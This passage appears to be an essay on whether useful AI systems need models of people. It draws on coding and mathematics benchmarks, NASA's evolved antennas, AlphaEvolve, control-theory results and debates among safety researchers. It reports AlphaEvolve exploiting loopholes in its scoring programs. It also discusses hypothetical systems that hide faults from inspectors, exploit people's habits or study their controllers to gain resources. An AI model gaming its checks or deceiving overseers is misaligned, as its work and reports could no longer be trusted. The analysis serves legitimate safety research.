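The criteria can be subtle. In one task, a maintainer wanted every warning in a program to go through one new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of each multi-line warning through the function, but sent the other lines directly to the function's current destination. Users would see exactly the same text, but if somebody later changed the destination, only the first line would go to the new one. The maintainer considered this a sufficient reason to reject the change.

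Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and 43% more of these mandatory criteria. Many of them concern thoroughness. If a user reports a bug in one part of a program and a similar part has the same bug, a thorough engineer fixes both. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% in October, GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, and the other six models in Cognition's comparison with the previous version between 17.7% and 28.6%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1% for Fable 5.2.

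A change scores zero if it fails any mandatory criterion, and otherwise it earns credit for each criterion it meets. The overall scores are therefore a lower bound on the percentage of changes that meet every mandatory criterion. If the criteria correctly capture what maintainers would accept, a maintainer would merge at least 49.1% of Fable 5.2's changes.

The criteria are themselves a specification, so FrontierCode is evidence that people can write down much of what ordinary tests omit. But writing them for one task took a maintainer at least a working week. The maintainers' past decisions were also an imperfect standard. In 80% of the tasks in the new version, the benchmark's reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because closer checking revealed cases the original had missed. One of these checks found a security flaw in code a project had already accepted.

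### Correct answers to the wrong question

One might expect a smaller gap between meeting a specification and being useful in mathematics, where a proof is either correct or not. Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the hundreds of unsolved problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran an AI research agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems that the site then listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports how many of Aletheia's answers passed each stage of checking.

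| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems listed as open | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's own checker considered possibly correct | 212 |
| Answers that mathematicians could definitely mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 |
| Answers to the intended question that seemed to be new | 5 |

Of the 63 correct answers, 50 (79%) answered a question that Erdős hadn't meant to ask. The most common cause was ambiguity. Aletheia had not been given the definitions that Bloom's site uses, and it often used a different but equally valid meaning of a technical term. In other cases, the site or Erdős had left out a condition, which made the problem too easy. Aletheia's solution to problem 75 was correct and non-trivial, but it solved a version that Erdős had misstated in his own paper and the site had copied accurately.

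A program that checks proofs can't detect a mistake in the statement being proved, because it only checks the proof against that statement. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) presents a proof that an AI system called Aristotle wrote in Lean. The problem's wording on the website was vague at the time, and it was unclear what Erdős had intended. Lean could confirm that the proof was correct, but people had to decide whether it settled the problem.

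Even some of the 13 answers to the intended questions were not worth much. Eight of the problems already had solutions in the literature. For instance, a passing remark in a 1981 paper answers problem 1089, though its authors seem not to have noticed. The experts who assessed the five apparently new answers thought none amounted to a research paper on its own. One did lead to a paper after mathematicians and AI systems generalised it. A problem's presence on Erdős's list was evidently not a strong sign that it was important, or even still open.

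The 79% probably overstates how often mathematical problems are badly stated. Leaving out a condition tends to make a problem easier, so flawed problems are more common among those a machine solves than on the list as a whole. A stronger system that also solved the difficult problems would give a lower proportion of irrelevant answers, even if nobody corrected the list.

*OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, probably has some flawed statements for the same reason. But it also describes an earlier project in which an AI system resolved 44 such conjectures, and a human reviewer found that none of the formal statements misrepresented the original. The language model Gemini had first chosen 500 of 2,649 conjectures as interesting and suitable for automated proof, which may have helped. Conjectures about sequences are also relatively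 easy to state precisely, because anyone can check a definition against the listed numbers.

Specifications can also exclude valuable work. *OEIS Open* gives credit only for proving or disproving a conjecture. Mathematicians would also value a result that linked one of these conjectures to a famous open problem, but it would earn no credit. This kind of error is harder to measure because people rarely look at what a formal check has rejected. METR did ask its maintainers to review 31 changes, covering 27 problems, that had failed the tests. The tests had rejected a valid change for only one of these problems.

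*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) consists of 68 open problems that people preselected for their interest. By September, GPT-6 Astra had resolved two of them with formally verified proofs. Readers have much better reason to think a solution worthwhile when the problem comes from this set than when it comes from Bloom's whole list, but that extra confidence comes from the people who chose the problems, not from the proof checker.

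### Work that nobody can check formally

Much valuable work can't be checked with anything like a pass-or-fail test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. For each one, the model had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and additional money for experiments. It had to produce a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded its work.

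The reviewers rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The model had done all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers thought it had chosen its data badly, drawn conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence, and written papers that were hard to understand. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, they found mostly the same failures.

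Two papers are too few to establish a failure rate. The judges also knew that AI had written them, and had spent months answering the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Both papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, so they didn't meet all the formal requirements. The study is therefore better evidence about work that lacks an adequate specification than about work that satisfies one.

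Its most relevant finding is that the AI reviewers the model could consult identified many of the faults that the human experts later considered most serious, but listed them among a lot of minor ones, and the model gave them all similar weight. The model responded to fundamental criticism by narrowing its claims and adding caveats, which made the papers more accurate but less interesting. As with the foundry's tests, a list of considerations wasn't enough without weights for how much each one mattered.

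Judging freelance work by whether a client would accept it falls somewhere between applying a fixed test and asking an open question. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents the written briefs and files from 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and game development. Human evaluators compared the results with the original professionals' work and judged whether a reasonable client would accept them. In October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. By November 2026, Anthropic had reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, compared with about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

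This is an enormous improvement in thirteen months, but the index doesn't directly measure what the briefs left out. It counts acceptable projects and doesn't show how many of the unacceptable ones did everything the brief asked. Many of the early failures were basic, such as incomplete work or files that wouldn't open, which clients would reject even if they had no unstated wishes.

### When the specification was enough

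In 2006, NASA launched three small satellites for a mission called Space Technology 5. Jason Lohn, Gregory Hornby and Derek Linden had used an evolutionary algorithm to design antennas for them. The algorithm started with random wire shapes, simulated how well each would send and receive signals, and repeatedly made altered copies of the best ones. The specification included the radio frequencies and the signal strength required in each direction. In tests on a mock-up of the satellite, a pair of evolved antennas was 93% efficient, compared with 38% for a pair of conventional ones.

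The algorithm is a real, though very narrow, example of a system that produced something useful without a model of humans. It wasn't given one, and it couldn't have acquired one by simulating wires.

But people still had to set the specification. Before the launch, NASA moved the satellites to a much lower orbit, where the antennas also had to work in directions that the original requirements had left out. The first evolved antennas still met the old specification just as well, but they no longer suited the mission. The algorithm could not have worked out NASA's change of plans from the physics of antennas. The team changed the scoring formula and had two new prototypes within a month.

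AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, also alters and selects designs, but its designs are computer programs and language models propose the alterations. One of its tasks was to improve how Google assigns jobs to the machines in its data centres. If a machine runs out of memory while half of its processing power is free, no further job can use that power. AlphaEvolve's solution was a short formula for choosing a machine:

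*score = −(c + m + c/m + m/c)*

Here c is the fraction of the machine's free processing power that the job would use, and m is the fraction of its free memory. The job goes to a machine with a high score. Suppose it would use half of both on one machine, but a quarter of the free processing power and three quarters of the free memory on another. The first machine scores −3 and the second about −4.3, so the job would go to the first, which would be left with equal fractions of both resources. Google reported that the formula had been in use for more than a year and recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average. Measurements in the real data centres agreed with the simulations.

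In a later study, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. It matched or improved on the best known results for many of them, but it also exploited loopholes in the programs that scored its answers. For example, if a condition had to hold everywhere but the program checked it only at certain points, AlphaEvolve could find an answer that satisfied it only at those points.

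The antenna and the scheduling formula succeeded partly because their scores measured something close to what people wanted. A strong signal in the right directions is most of what people want from a satellite antenna, and spare computing capacity helps Google whatever its customers are running. Engineers could also check the simulations against real antennas and data centres. Above all, people had already decided that the satellites should communicate and that wasted capacity was worth reducing.

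Even in the data centres, Google considered more than the score. It preferred AlphaEvolve's formula to a deep-learning solution partly because engineers could read the formula, predict what it would do and fix it if it went wrong. METR's maintainers found much the same qualities lacking in code that passed its tests.

A similar division of labour can work in research. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes FrontierCS 2, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley. Its creators deleted the code for the main contribution of each of 48 published computer science papers. AI agents then had five hours, without internet access, to write a replacement that performed better than the original. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of the 48. Opus 4.8 had failed on both of Kirgis and colleagues' questions, and some of the difference may be due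 to the newer model. But the original researchers had also done a lot of the work by finding a question worth asking and a way to measure success.

### Better engineers or better guesses about people?

AI systems now satisfy human reviewers much more often than they did in 2025. They may have become better at engineering, or better at predicting what reviewers want. A human-blind system could improve only at engineering.

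METR's data contain evidence that models can be about equally good at passing tests but differ in the quality of their code. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 problems, compared with 60 for Claude Opus 4 and 63 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its code quality was substantially worse than theirs. Most of the improvement from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was also in code quality. Anthropic's models may have learned more about what reviewers like, or they may just have learned to write simpler programs, which is partly a technical skill.

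A comparison of benchmarks points more towards engineering. Terminal-Bench 4 tests whether models can complete difficult technical tasks with very detailed instructions, so a model has little need to guess what anyone wants. For example, one task asks for a faster version of a program that compares networks, and the instructions list what the new version must include, what it can leave out and how fast it must be. The table combines scores from FrontierCode 2.0 and Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) for the three models that appear in both.

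| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 57.9% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 21.5% |

SWE-2 was about three points behind GPT-6 Astra on the older version of FrontierCode and 19 points behind on the newer version, FrontierCode 2.0. The gap may have grown because the larger tasks in FrontierCode 2.0 require more engineering skill, rather than because SWE-2 was much worse at working out what maintainers want. SWE-2 was 31 points behind even on Terminal-Bench 4, where the instructions explain almost everything.

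Cognition made SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further in programming, with rewards for successful work. This raised its score by about six points on each of the three benchmarks. If the training had mainly taught the model what maintainers like, the gain on Terminal-Bench 4 would probably have been smaller. However, the comparison covers only three models, and an overall score doesn't show which criteria a model failed.

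All the systems discussed here except NASA's algorithm were trained on enormous amounts of human writing, including documented programs and mathematical papers, which they could use to infer what a short request didn't state. Their failures are good evidence that specifications leave things out, but they don't show how often a human-blind system would fail. Such a system would probably do worse with the same short requests, but its designers would have good reason to write longer ones or to choose problems like the antenna, where the specification leaves little out.

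A more direct experiment would give the same model each FrontierCode task twice, once with the usual short request and once with all of the maintainer's criteria. Failures that remained with the full list would be failures of engineering, and those that disappeared would be due to missing information about what the maintainer wanted. Since the maintainer had been able to write this information down, they could also give it to a human-blind system.

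## Does pursuing a purpose-relative quality require a model of people?

A thermostat keeps people comfortable without representing any of them. Someone decided that the room should be at about 20 °C and set the dial, and since then the thermostat has only had to compare the room's temperature with that setting. It doesn't need the sympathy that Hume's visitor needed to enjoy a convenient house. This looks like a counterexample to step 2 of the objection, which holds that a system must represent whoever has the purpose in order to pursue a purpose-relative quality.

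One could fairly reply that the thermostat pursues 20 °C and not comfort, since it keeps the room at 20 °C even if someone there develops a fever, until somebody turns the dial. But the same is true of the algorithm that designed NASA's antennas, which pursued signal strengths and still produced something useful. People deciding whether to build human-blind systems will probably care more about whether the results are useful than about whether the system can be said to "pursue" usefulness.

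### What a thermostat has to model

In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". If even a thermostat has to be a model, perhaps it models people. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that, despite its title, the theorem covers only regulators that aren't unnecessarily complex. Using a different idea of a model, they prove a version that covers every regulator and makes clear what the model is about.

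They start with an agent, its environment and a *good set*, which contains the combined states of the two in which the agent is doing its job. For a thermostat, these might be all the states in which the room is between 19 and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if some non-empty set of states R lies inside the good set and the system never leaves R once it is there. An observer can then interpret each state x of the agent as a belief about the environment:

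*ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}*

An agent in state x "believes" that the environment is in one of the states y paired with x in R. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change consistently as the agent acts and senses, and that the agent always believes its goal is satisfied.

Suppose a thermostat starts heating when the room cools to 20 °C and stops when it reaches 24 °C, and the temperature never overshoots either threshold by more than a degree. While the thermostat is heating, an observer can interpret it as believing that the room is between 19 and 24 °C, and while it is idle, as believing that the room is between 20 and 25 °C.

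Both beliefs are about the room. People are involved only in choosing the good set, which Virgo and colleagues treat as imposed by an observer rather than as a physical property of the system. If that observer is the machine's designer, the good set is part of the specification. Under the theorem, then, a regulator has a model of whatever it regulates, but it needn't have one of the person who chose the good set.

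The model can also be trivial. A doorstop never changes state, so under the theorem it counts as having one belief, which never changes either. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue.

### When people are part of the machinery

Some thermostats might need to predict people for a different reason. In an office, people warm the air when they arrive and cool it when they open windows. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) describes a result from control theory, the internal model principle, that under certain conditions a controller can perfectly cancel a class of disturbances only if it contains a copy of the process that generates them. If the staff come and go on a daily cycle, a perfect controller would have to reproduce that cycle. That copy would count as a model of people because it represents what they will do, though it might be only a repeating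 curve.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result about agents that can achieve many goals. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot has to either fix a faulty machine or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, it has to weigh how likely each option is to succeed, so its choice reveals something about those probabilities. An observer can work out how an agent expects the world to behave by giving it many either-or goals like this one.

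Suppose the agent achieves every goal with up to n successive steps at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. If an action leads to some outcome with probability P, the observer can estimate P from the agent's choices with an error of at most:

*√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))*

For an outcome with a probability of 50% and an agent with a δ of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.25 if the agent can handle goals with ten steps, and about 0.07 if it can handle 100. Agents that pursue only immediate results don't need such a model. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent can observe its whole environment. This is a serious limitation when the environment includes people, because nobody can observe what they are thinking. But *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partly hidden environments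 and to agents that act partly at random, although random behaviour makes the recovered model less accurate.

In these theorems, the goal is an input, so the agent doesn't have to work out who set it or why. But it does need to know how its environment works, and the environment may contain people. The maintenance robot may need to know where engineers go at lunchtime. A system that ran a city's buses for a year would need to know how many drivers leave their cars at home when the service improves. The antenna algorithm needed no information about people, because radio waves behave the same way whatever people do.

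The buses and the antennas both serve human purposes, but only the buses require a model of people, because people's reactions help determine whether the buses succeed.

### What travel time leaves out

The AI safety researcher Charlie Steiner called Kumar and Garrabrant's transit example an unusually easy case. Steiner argued that concise measures that don't refer to people, such as travel time and reliability, capture what makes a transit system good, whereas nobody can write down human values in general so concisely. If so, engineers could give these measures to a system that doesn't model people, much as they set a thermostat.

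A program can compute travel times from a map and a timetable without any information about what people want. But the two measures leave out a lot, including which journeys to count.

| What the measures leave out | What designers could add | What this would tell the system about people |
|---|---|---|
| Where passengers need to go | A map of homes, jobs, schools and hospitals | Where they spend their time |
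| Steps that stop a wheelchair user from boarding | A maximum height for steps | What their bodies and equipment can manage |
| Waiting in the rain, which is worse than sitting on a bus | A higher weight for each minute of waiting | One number about what they dislike |
| Districts with few passengers | A share of the budget for coverage | One number about what the town thinks is fair |
| Drivers who might switch to the bus | A formula that predicts ridership from fares and frequency | What they will do if the service changes |
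| Passengers who avoid a station because they think it is dangerous | A rule that stations must be well lit, or a model of what makes people afraid | Nothing about their thoughts, or a great deal |

The first four additions are facts about places and bodies, or numbers. The ridership formula predicts choices, but engineers could fit it to past records without explaining why anyone takes the bus. For the last row, a rule about lighting would let the system build safer-looking stations without knowing that anyone is afraid. But to find new ways to make passengers feel safe, it would need to know what frightens them, and it might discover that suppressing crime reports works as well as installing lamps.

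So Steiner's point holds for much of the transit system, as long as people can think of everything that belongs in the table's first column, which could easily have had fifty entries.

### Shah's argument from bits

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, gave a more general argument against Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal. An AI system could behave in an enormous number of ways, and people want only a few of them. Selecting those few takes information, which Shah measures in bits, where each bit halves the number of possible behaviours or goals. He counts even an instruction to prefer low-impact plans, all else being equal, as providing a few bits.

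The system also has to interpret the bits correctly. Shah worries that an instruction to limit impact strictly enough to prevent every catastrophe would produce a system that never did anything. Such a system would treat a few bits of guidance as if they settled exactly what to do. Shah is more hopeful about systems that infer people's preferences from the state of the world, which contains more bits, because a system can treat those bits as evidence rather than a final answer.

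On this view, the most useful systems will be those that obtain and correctly interpret the most bits of information about what people want, and act sensibly where they are still uncertain. But a system with a good idea of what people want understands people well enough to model them, perhaps only implicitly, and this brings back all the dangers that Kumar and Garrabrant hoped to avoid. A system that avoids those dangers has to work with fewer bits, which limits how useful it can be. Shah compares the rule-based Siri of 2019 with Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*.

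Shah accepts that people could probably build systems without human models, but they would have to give up performance. That seems realistic only if the whole world coordinates or one group gets far ahead of everyone else. Shah also thinks methods such as sealing a system off or making it easy to interrupt seem to work without human models only because they address safety and not usefulness. The possible exception is a tool with a formal specification, though Shah expects such tools to have limited uses.

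Suppose a town has 30 streets, and each can have a bus route or not. There are 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible networks, so choosing one takes 30 bits of information. If the council decides street by street, all 30 bits come from people.

Now suppose the council adopts a formula that divides the budget between ridership and coverage, as Walker recommends, and a program applies it to a map of homes and jobs. The council only has to choose a whole-number percentage from 0 to 100, so the program can produce at most 101 different networks. The choice of 60 percent therefore supplies at most log₂(101) bits, or about 6.7. The other 23 or so bits come from the map and the formula.

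The formula also contains information about people, because somebody had to decide that ridership and coverage were worth having and how to measure them. But engineers could use the same formula in every city, whereas a street-by-street plan would need new decisions each time. So selecting a behaviour can take far more bits than stating its purpose, with facts about the world making up the difference. Shah moves too quickly from the number of bits needed to select a behaviour to the number needed to state its purpose.

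The argument is much stronger for a general assistant. Someone who asks it to plan a funeral and then answer a difficult letter from a cousin relies on it to know hundreds of things that no formula contains. The most useful general systems of 2026 learned from human writing, as Shah would have expected.

### An imprint or a model

Even a system that contains many bits of information about people may not have a model of them. Suppose a lock has five pins, each of which can be at any of six heights. A key that fits it carries log₂(6⁵), or about 12.9 bits, of information about the lock. The key has an imprint of the lock, which is enough to open it, but it doesn't represent what would happen if a locksmith replaced the second pin.

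The number on a thermostat's dial is an imprint of somebody's wishes in the same way. If that number counts as a human model because it "represents what people want", then step 2 is true but no longer supports the rest of the objection. Any system with a useful task would have a human model, including a thermostat, and the researchers who want human-blind systems have no reason to forbid thermostats.

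A better test is whether the system can use its information to predict people in situations its designers never described. The ridership formula passes to a small degree, since it can estimate the effect of a fare that no one has tried. The 60 percent fails, because the program would go on using it even if the town came to care more about coverage.

The boundary between having a model of people and not having one isn't sharp. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for many different things, and that even a rule for choosing actions can be viewed as implicitly containing a model. It also says that a model needs to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose, so a crude model of people still counts as one. A specification that recorded thousands of people's wishes in thousands of situations would allow quite good guesses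 about what people would want in the next situation. Shah's worry about implicit models would then be justified, even if nobody had set out to build a model.

### How information about people leaks in

A capable system might also work backwards from an imprint to the people who left it. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge this problem, which they call implicit human models. They think it would be hard to specify the task of designing a transit system without modelling people at all, because the system is for people to use. A capable machine could infer a fair amount about its makers from the height of the seats and the extra buses at eight in the morning.

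Kumar and Garrabrant also refer to research by Shah and others on using the state of the world to infer what people want. If a vase is intact in the middle of a busy room, for example, people have probably been taking care not to knock it over. The choice of training data may matter more than any single clue. *Thoughts on Human Models* suggests that an AI trained in an artificial world generated by a program is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video.

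Jan Kulveit, who also works on AI safety, goes further and thinks that almost every practical concept is implicitly human, except perhaps quantum field theory, the basic theory of particles and forces. Proposals for measuring an AI system's side effects illustrate the problem. To judge whether a machine has left a room as it found it, one has to ignore the movement of trillions of air molecules but count one broken cup. Physicists call grouping states in this way coarse-graining, and Kulveit suspects that designers usually choose the groups according to what people value.

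Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Garrabrant's, replied that the goal was to avoid particular hazards, and that independence from humans had no value in itself. If a definition of "human-independent" implies that only the concepts of fundamental physics are safe, it is the wrong definition. Kulveit thought fundamental physics could still serve as a benchmark, because comparing a system with it might reveal where information about people had entered. Kulveit also warned that trying to minimise human modelling might reduce it but make what remains harder to detect.

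Bensinger's reply is convincing on the definition. The concept of a cup partly reflects human hands, but it doesn't help a machine deceive anyone. Kulveit's separate warning remains a problem for anyone who has to check whether a system is human-blind, because a suspicious model of people is easier to find when it is named in the code than when it is spread across concepts of seats and timetables.

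### Degrees of human modelling

If the aim is to avoid hazards, it helps to distinguish the kinds of information about people that a system might have.

| Information | How a transit designer might use it | What a faulty system might do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Body measurements | To choose the width of seats | Make the seats too narrow |
| Traffic counts | To put more buses on busy streets | Send the buses where nobody is |
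| Predicted choices | To estimate how many people a lower fare would attract | Find prices and defaults that exploit people's habits |
| Models of belief | To predict what an inspector will conclude from a report | Write a report that hides the network's faults |

A body measurement, like the size of the cook's hand, isn't a human model. A traffic count becomes a human model, in a weak sense, when a system uses it to forecast tomorrow's traffic. The dangers that worry Kumar and Garrabrant come mostly from the cases in the last two rows.

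The table also helps with another danger: programmers might accidentally reverse the sign of a system's goal. A system that maximised travel time would produce terrible buses, but Kumar and Garrabrant think the very worst outcomes depend on information about people's preferences. Something similar happened on a small scale when OpenAI was training its language model GPT-2 on people's ratings and a programming error reversed the reward. The model learned to write sexually explicit text, because OpenAI had told the raters to give such text very low ratings. The researchers were asleep and found the problem only when training had finished.

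Even predicting people's choices can be harmless. One critic of Kumar and Garrabrant imagined a police data scientist who uses simple statistics to predict which crimes detectives will solve, so that the detectives can focus on those. Few people would cancel the project out of fear that the program could soon plan a perfect crime. Its predictions depend on what criminals and detectives do, but it has no way to reason about how to fool either.

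On this scale, the behaviorist genie proposed by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky could use body measurements and traffic counts, and perhaps a ridership formula if that were on its list of approved models. Arbital also mentions a possible exception for the genie's programmers, some of whose intentions it could model better, though not well enough to manipulate them. The genie therefore isn't quite human-blind by a strict definition.

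Enforcing the list would be difficult. According to Arbital, the genie would need to reliably detect when it was trying to model a human, including when it was modelling something that humans partly affect. Humans affect nearly everything that a system working on cities would model. Human monitors could approve each new subject instead, but they couldn't keep up with a system that proposed a new one every second.

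An anonymous commenter on the entry questions whether the restriction would help much, arguing that if a system is under control only until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble in another way. The commenter may be right, but a second safeguard is still worth having if it fails independently of the first. If each works 60% of the time, there is an 84% chance that at least one works.

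Garrabrant has since given a different reason for excluding people altogether, which applies even if some reasoning about them is safe. Good ways of dealing with people shade into bad ones, as honest explanation shades into manipulation, so it is hard to draw a line between them. The line between thinking about transistors and thinking about people may be much easier to draw and monitor. If Garrabrant is right, a rule that allowed the first two rows of the table and banned the last two might be less safe in practice than a cruder rule that banned all four.

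### Even low impact depends on what people care about

Some safety researchers hope to make a system safe by limiting how much it changes the world. Stuart Armstrong, who has tried to define low impact formally, argues that even this requires some information about what people want.

Armstrong imagines an AI system with four possible outputs. Three of them turn on a green, red or blue light, and the fourth either turns on a yellow light or starts a nuclear war. Everyone agrees that starting a nuclear war isn't a low-impact action, but a utility function, which is a rule for scoring outcomes, can score it as one. For example, a function could give 100 points if the room has no yellow light during a certain hour and subtract a huge number if it has one. By that function, the war has little impact and the yellow light is a catastrophe. No system can have a low impact by every possible utility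 function, for much the same reason that no design is useful for every possible purpose.

Designers therefore have to say which changes matter. They can't work this out from physics alone, because every action has irreversible effects that spread outwards for ever. They might tell a robot to avoid smashing vases but ignore its effects on air currents, and that instruction already contains a simplified version of human preferences. Armstrong thinks such an instruction is much easier to write than a complete account of human values, since people who disagree about politics and morality mostly agree that a robot shouldn't smash vases.

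One critic thought the yellow-light function too contrived to matter. The critic argued that engineers often make good progress on problems that can't be solved in full generality, and that a system that divided the world up sensibly would probably never take such a function seriously. On this view, informal reasoning might justify considerable confidence in a low-impact system, though not confidence that it would fail less than once in a billion times. Armstrong agreed that the function was unreasonable but said this was his point, because somebody has to define what is reasonable.

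Another critic argued that designers should limit changes to how well an agent *could* achieve its goals, rather than changes to the score itself. A war would then count as a huge change for nearly any goal, because it destroys so many options. This approach may reduce how much designers have to specify about human preferences, but they would still have to choose whose options to protect and over what period, as with Turner and colleagues' measure of POWER.

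Armstrong's argument is persuasive as a claim about the information a robot needs, but the robot doesn't need a model of people to use that information. A list of things not to break reflects human purposes, yet a robot can follow it without knowing why people keep vases.

### Judging the results or the reasoning

Besides writing specifications, people teach AI systems by giving them feedback. In a 2021 discussion, Garrabrant and Shah tried to work out how much a system would learn about people from this feedback.

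Shah first claimed that whether a system needs to model people depends mainly on its task. A system that sells things has to learn about customers, whereas one that solves physics problems mostly learns physics, even if people check its answers. Garrabrant replied that it also depends on what people check. If they judge only the results, the feedback can be nearly independent of them, since a bridge either carries the load or collapses. If they also judge how the system reasoned, their comments will reflect how people think, which arguments convince them and what they tend to overlook.

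Shah accepted this and said it was a change of mind. Shah guessed that feedback on reasoning might multiply the information about people tenfold for a physics system but add only about 1% for one that works in sales or marketing. Shah said the tenfold figure was made up, so the numbers show only the direction of the effect.

Without that feedback, a system learns only from results and has to discover how to reason by something like evolution. Garrabrant conceded that such a system might reason in alien ways that people would struggle to understand. Designers would trade the risk of a system that can model its overseers for the risk of one whose thinking they can't follow. Garrabrant wasn't sure which risk was worse, and wanted researchers to explore both approaches because the risks are so different.

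Developers may also end up building human models into their systems because this is the easiest way to make the systems capable. Kumar and Garrabrant had already suggested that engineers might want to copy aspects of human thought to improve performance, and that information about human preferences might be hard to separate from those aspects. Shah similarly predicted in 2021 that learning general reasoning from humans would usually be much easier than rediscovering it. These are reasons to expect human models in practice, but they don't imply that usefulness requires them. Shah cited AlphaFold as an example of advanced scientific work done without human models, but doubted that the same approach would produce good scientific reasoning in general.

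Shah was more worried about systems far more capable than people. A physics system with goals of its own might want more resources, which would give it a reason to study the people who control them. Richens and colleagues' theorem supports this concern, since an agent that can pursue long-term goals in a world full of people needs to know how that world works. A human-blind system is therefore more likely to stay human-blind if it only designs things than if it also acts in the world to get them built.

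### The form of step 2 that survives

Step 2 is false as it stands, because thermostats, antennas and Walker's formula can all serve people without representing them. A weaker version is true:

*To serve a purpose reliably, a system needs information that somebody or something has derived from that purpose.*

The word "reliably" is needed because a system might produce something useful by accident. The information can be a set point, a percentage or a list of things not to break. This version does not support step 4, because a human-blind system can have information that reflects people's purposes without having a model of people.

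A system needs a model of people for two kinds of task. The first kind requires it to work out for itself what people want, as an assistant must when somebody asks it to plan a funeral. The second kind depends on predicting how people will react, as in getting drivers to switch to the bus. For the second kind, a crude model may be enough, and people can sometimes supply its predictions as fixed numbers.

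Someone could still defend the original step by using "pursue" in a stricter sense, in which a system pursues comfort only if it would change its target when people stopped finding 20 °C comfortable. A thermostat wouldn't do that, and the antenna algorithm would have kept improving antennas for its intended orbit even if NASA had abandoned that orbit. To notice such a change without being told, a system would need evidence about the people concerned and some way to interpret it. In this sense, step 2 is roughly right, and a human-blind system can't pursue usefulness on its own.

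A system without a model of people can still be part of an arrangement that tracks their purposes, provided somebody keeps its specification up to date. For a thermostat, that means turning a dial, while for a city's buses it could mean surveys, public meetings and an election.

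## If people must do the judging, can they?

When a system has no model of people, they must do more than keep its specification up to date. They must also decide what it should work on and which of its results to keep. A town could do both for its buses, since it needs only one network and will use it for years. It is much less clear that people could do both for a system that produced thousands of designs or theorems.

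### Thinking up the theorems

Yudkowsky wrote a dialogue about how restricted an AI would have to be to be safe. Alice proposes a system that only answers questions. Bob keeps pointing out ways it could still do harm, such as manipulating whoever reads the answers, and Alice keeps adding restrictions. She ends up with a machine that can only try to prove theorems that people have stated beforehand, from the standard axioms of set theory. A checker examines the proof and outputs a single 0 or 1, and thermite then destroys the checker. Bob agrees that this might work, but complains that the machine is now useless.

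Alice suggests asking the machine about the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how far the number of primes can stray from the usual estimate. Bob asks how the answer would save the world. He works on the theory of safe AI, and says he and his colleagues hardly ever know exactly which theorem they want without also knowing whether it is true. When that happens, it lasts about a week. He says the machine would have put some areas of mathematics decades ahead, but his own only a week or a month ahead, because most of the work there is thinking up the theorems. Alice suggests letting the machine propose theorems too. Bob replies that a machine with that much choice over its output could influence the design of later AI systems, so it would no longer be safe.

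Alice's example is no longer hypothetical. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works for Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, more than anyone could read, but volunteers checked it in a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. The formal statement must mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, the code must compile, it must prove exactly that statement, and independent proof checkers must accept the proof. Computers did most of the checking. Only the first check required people to think about what the mathematics meant, and experts had already vetted the statement because it was part of Mathlib.

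So when people have stated a question precisely, judging the answer can take very little effort. Bob's complaint is about having to state the question. He may be a little too dismissive of single bits, because mathematicians had already proved many theorems that hold if the Riemann hypothesis is true, and a 1 from Alice's machine would have established all of them at once. But people had been asking this question for 167 years, and few others are as well chosen. AI systems are also working through such questions quickly. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a report that OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt. If this continues, a growing share of the remaining work will probably be like Bob's, where somebody first has to work out what to ask.

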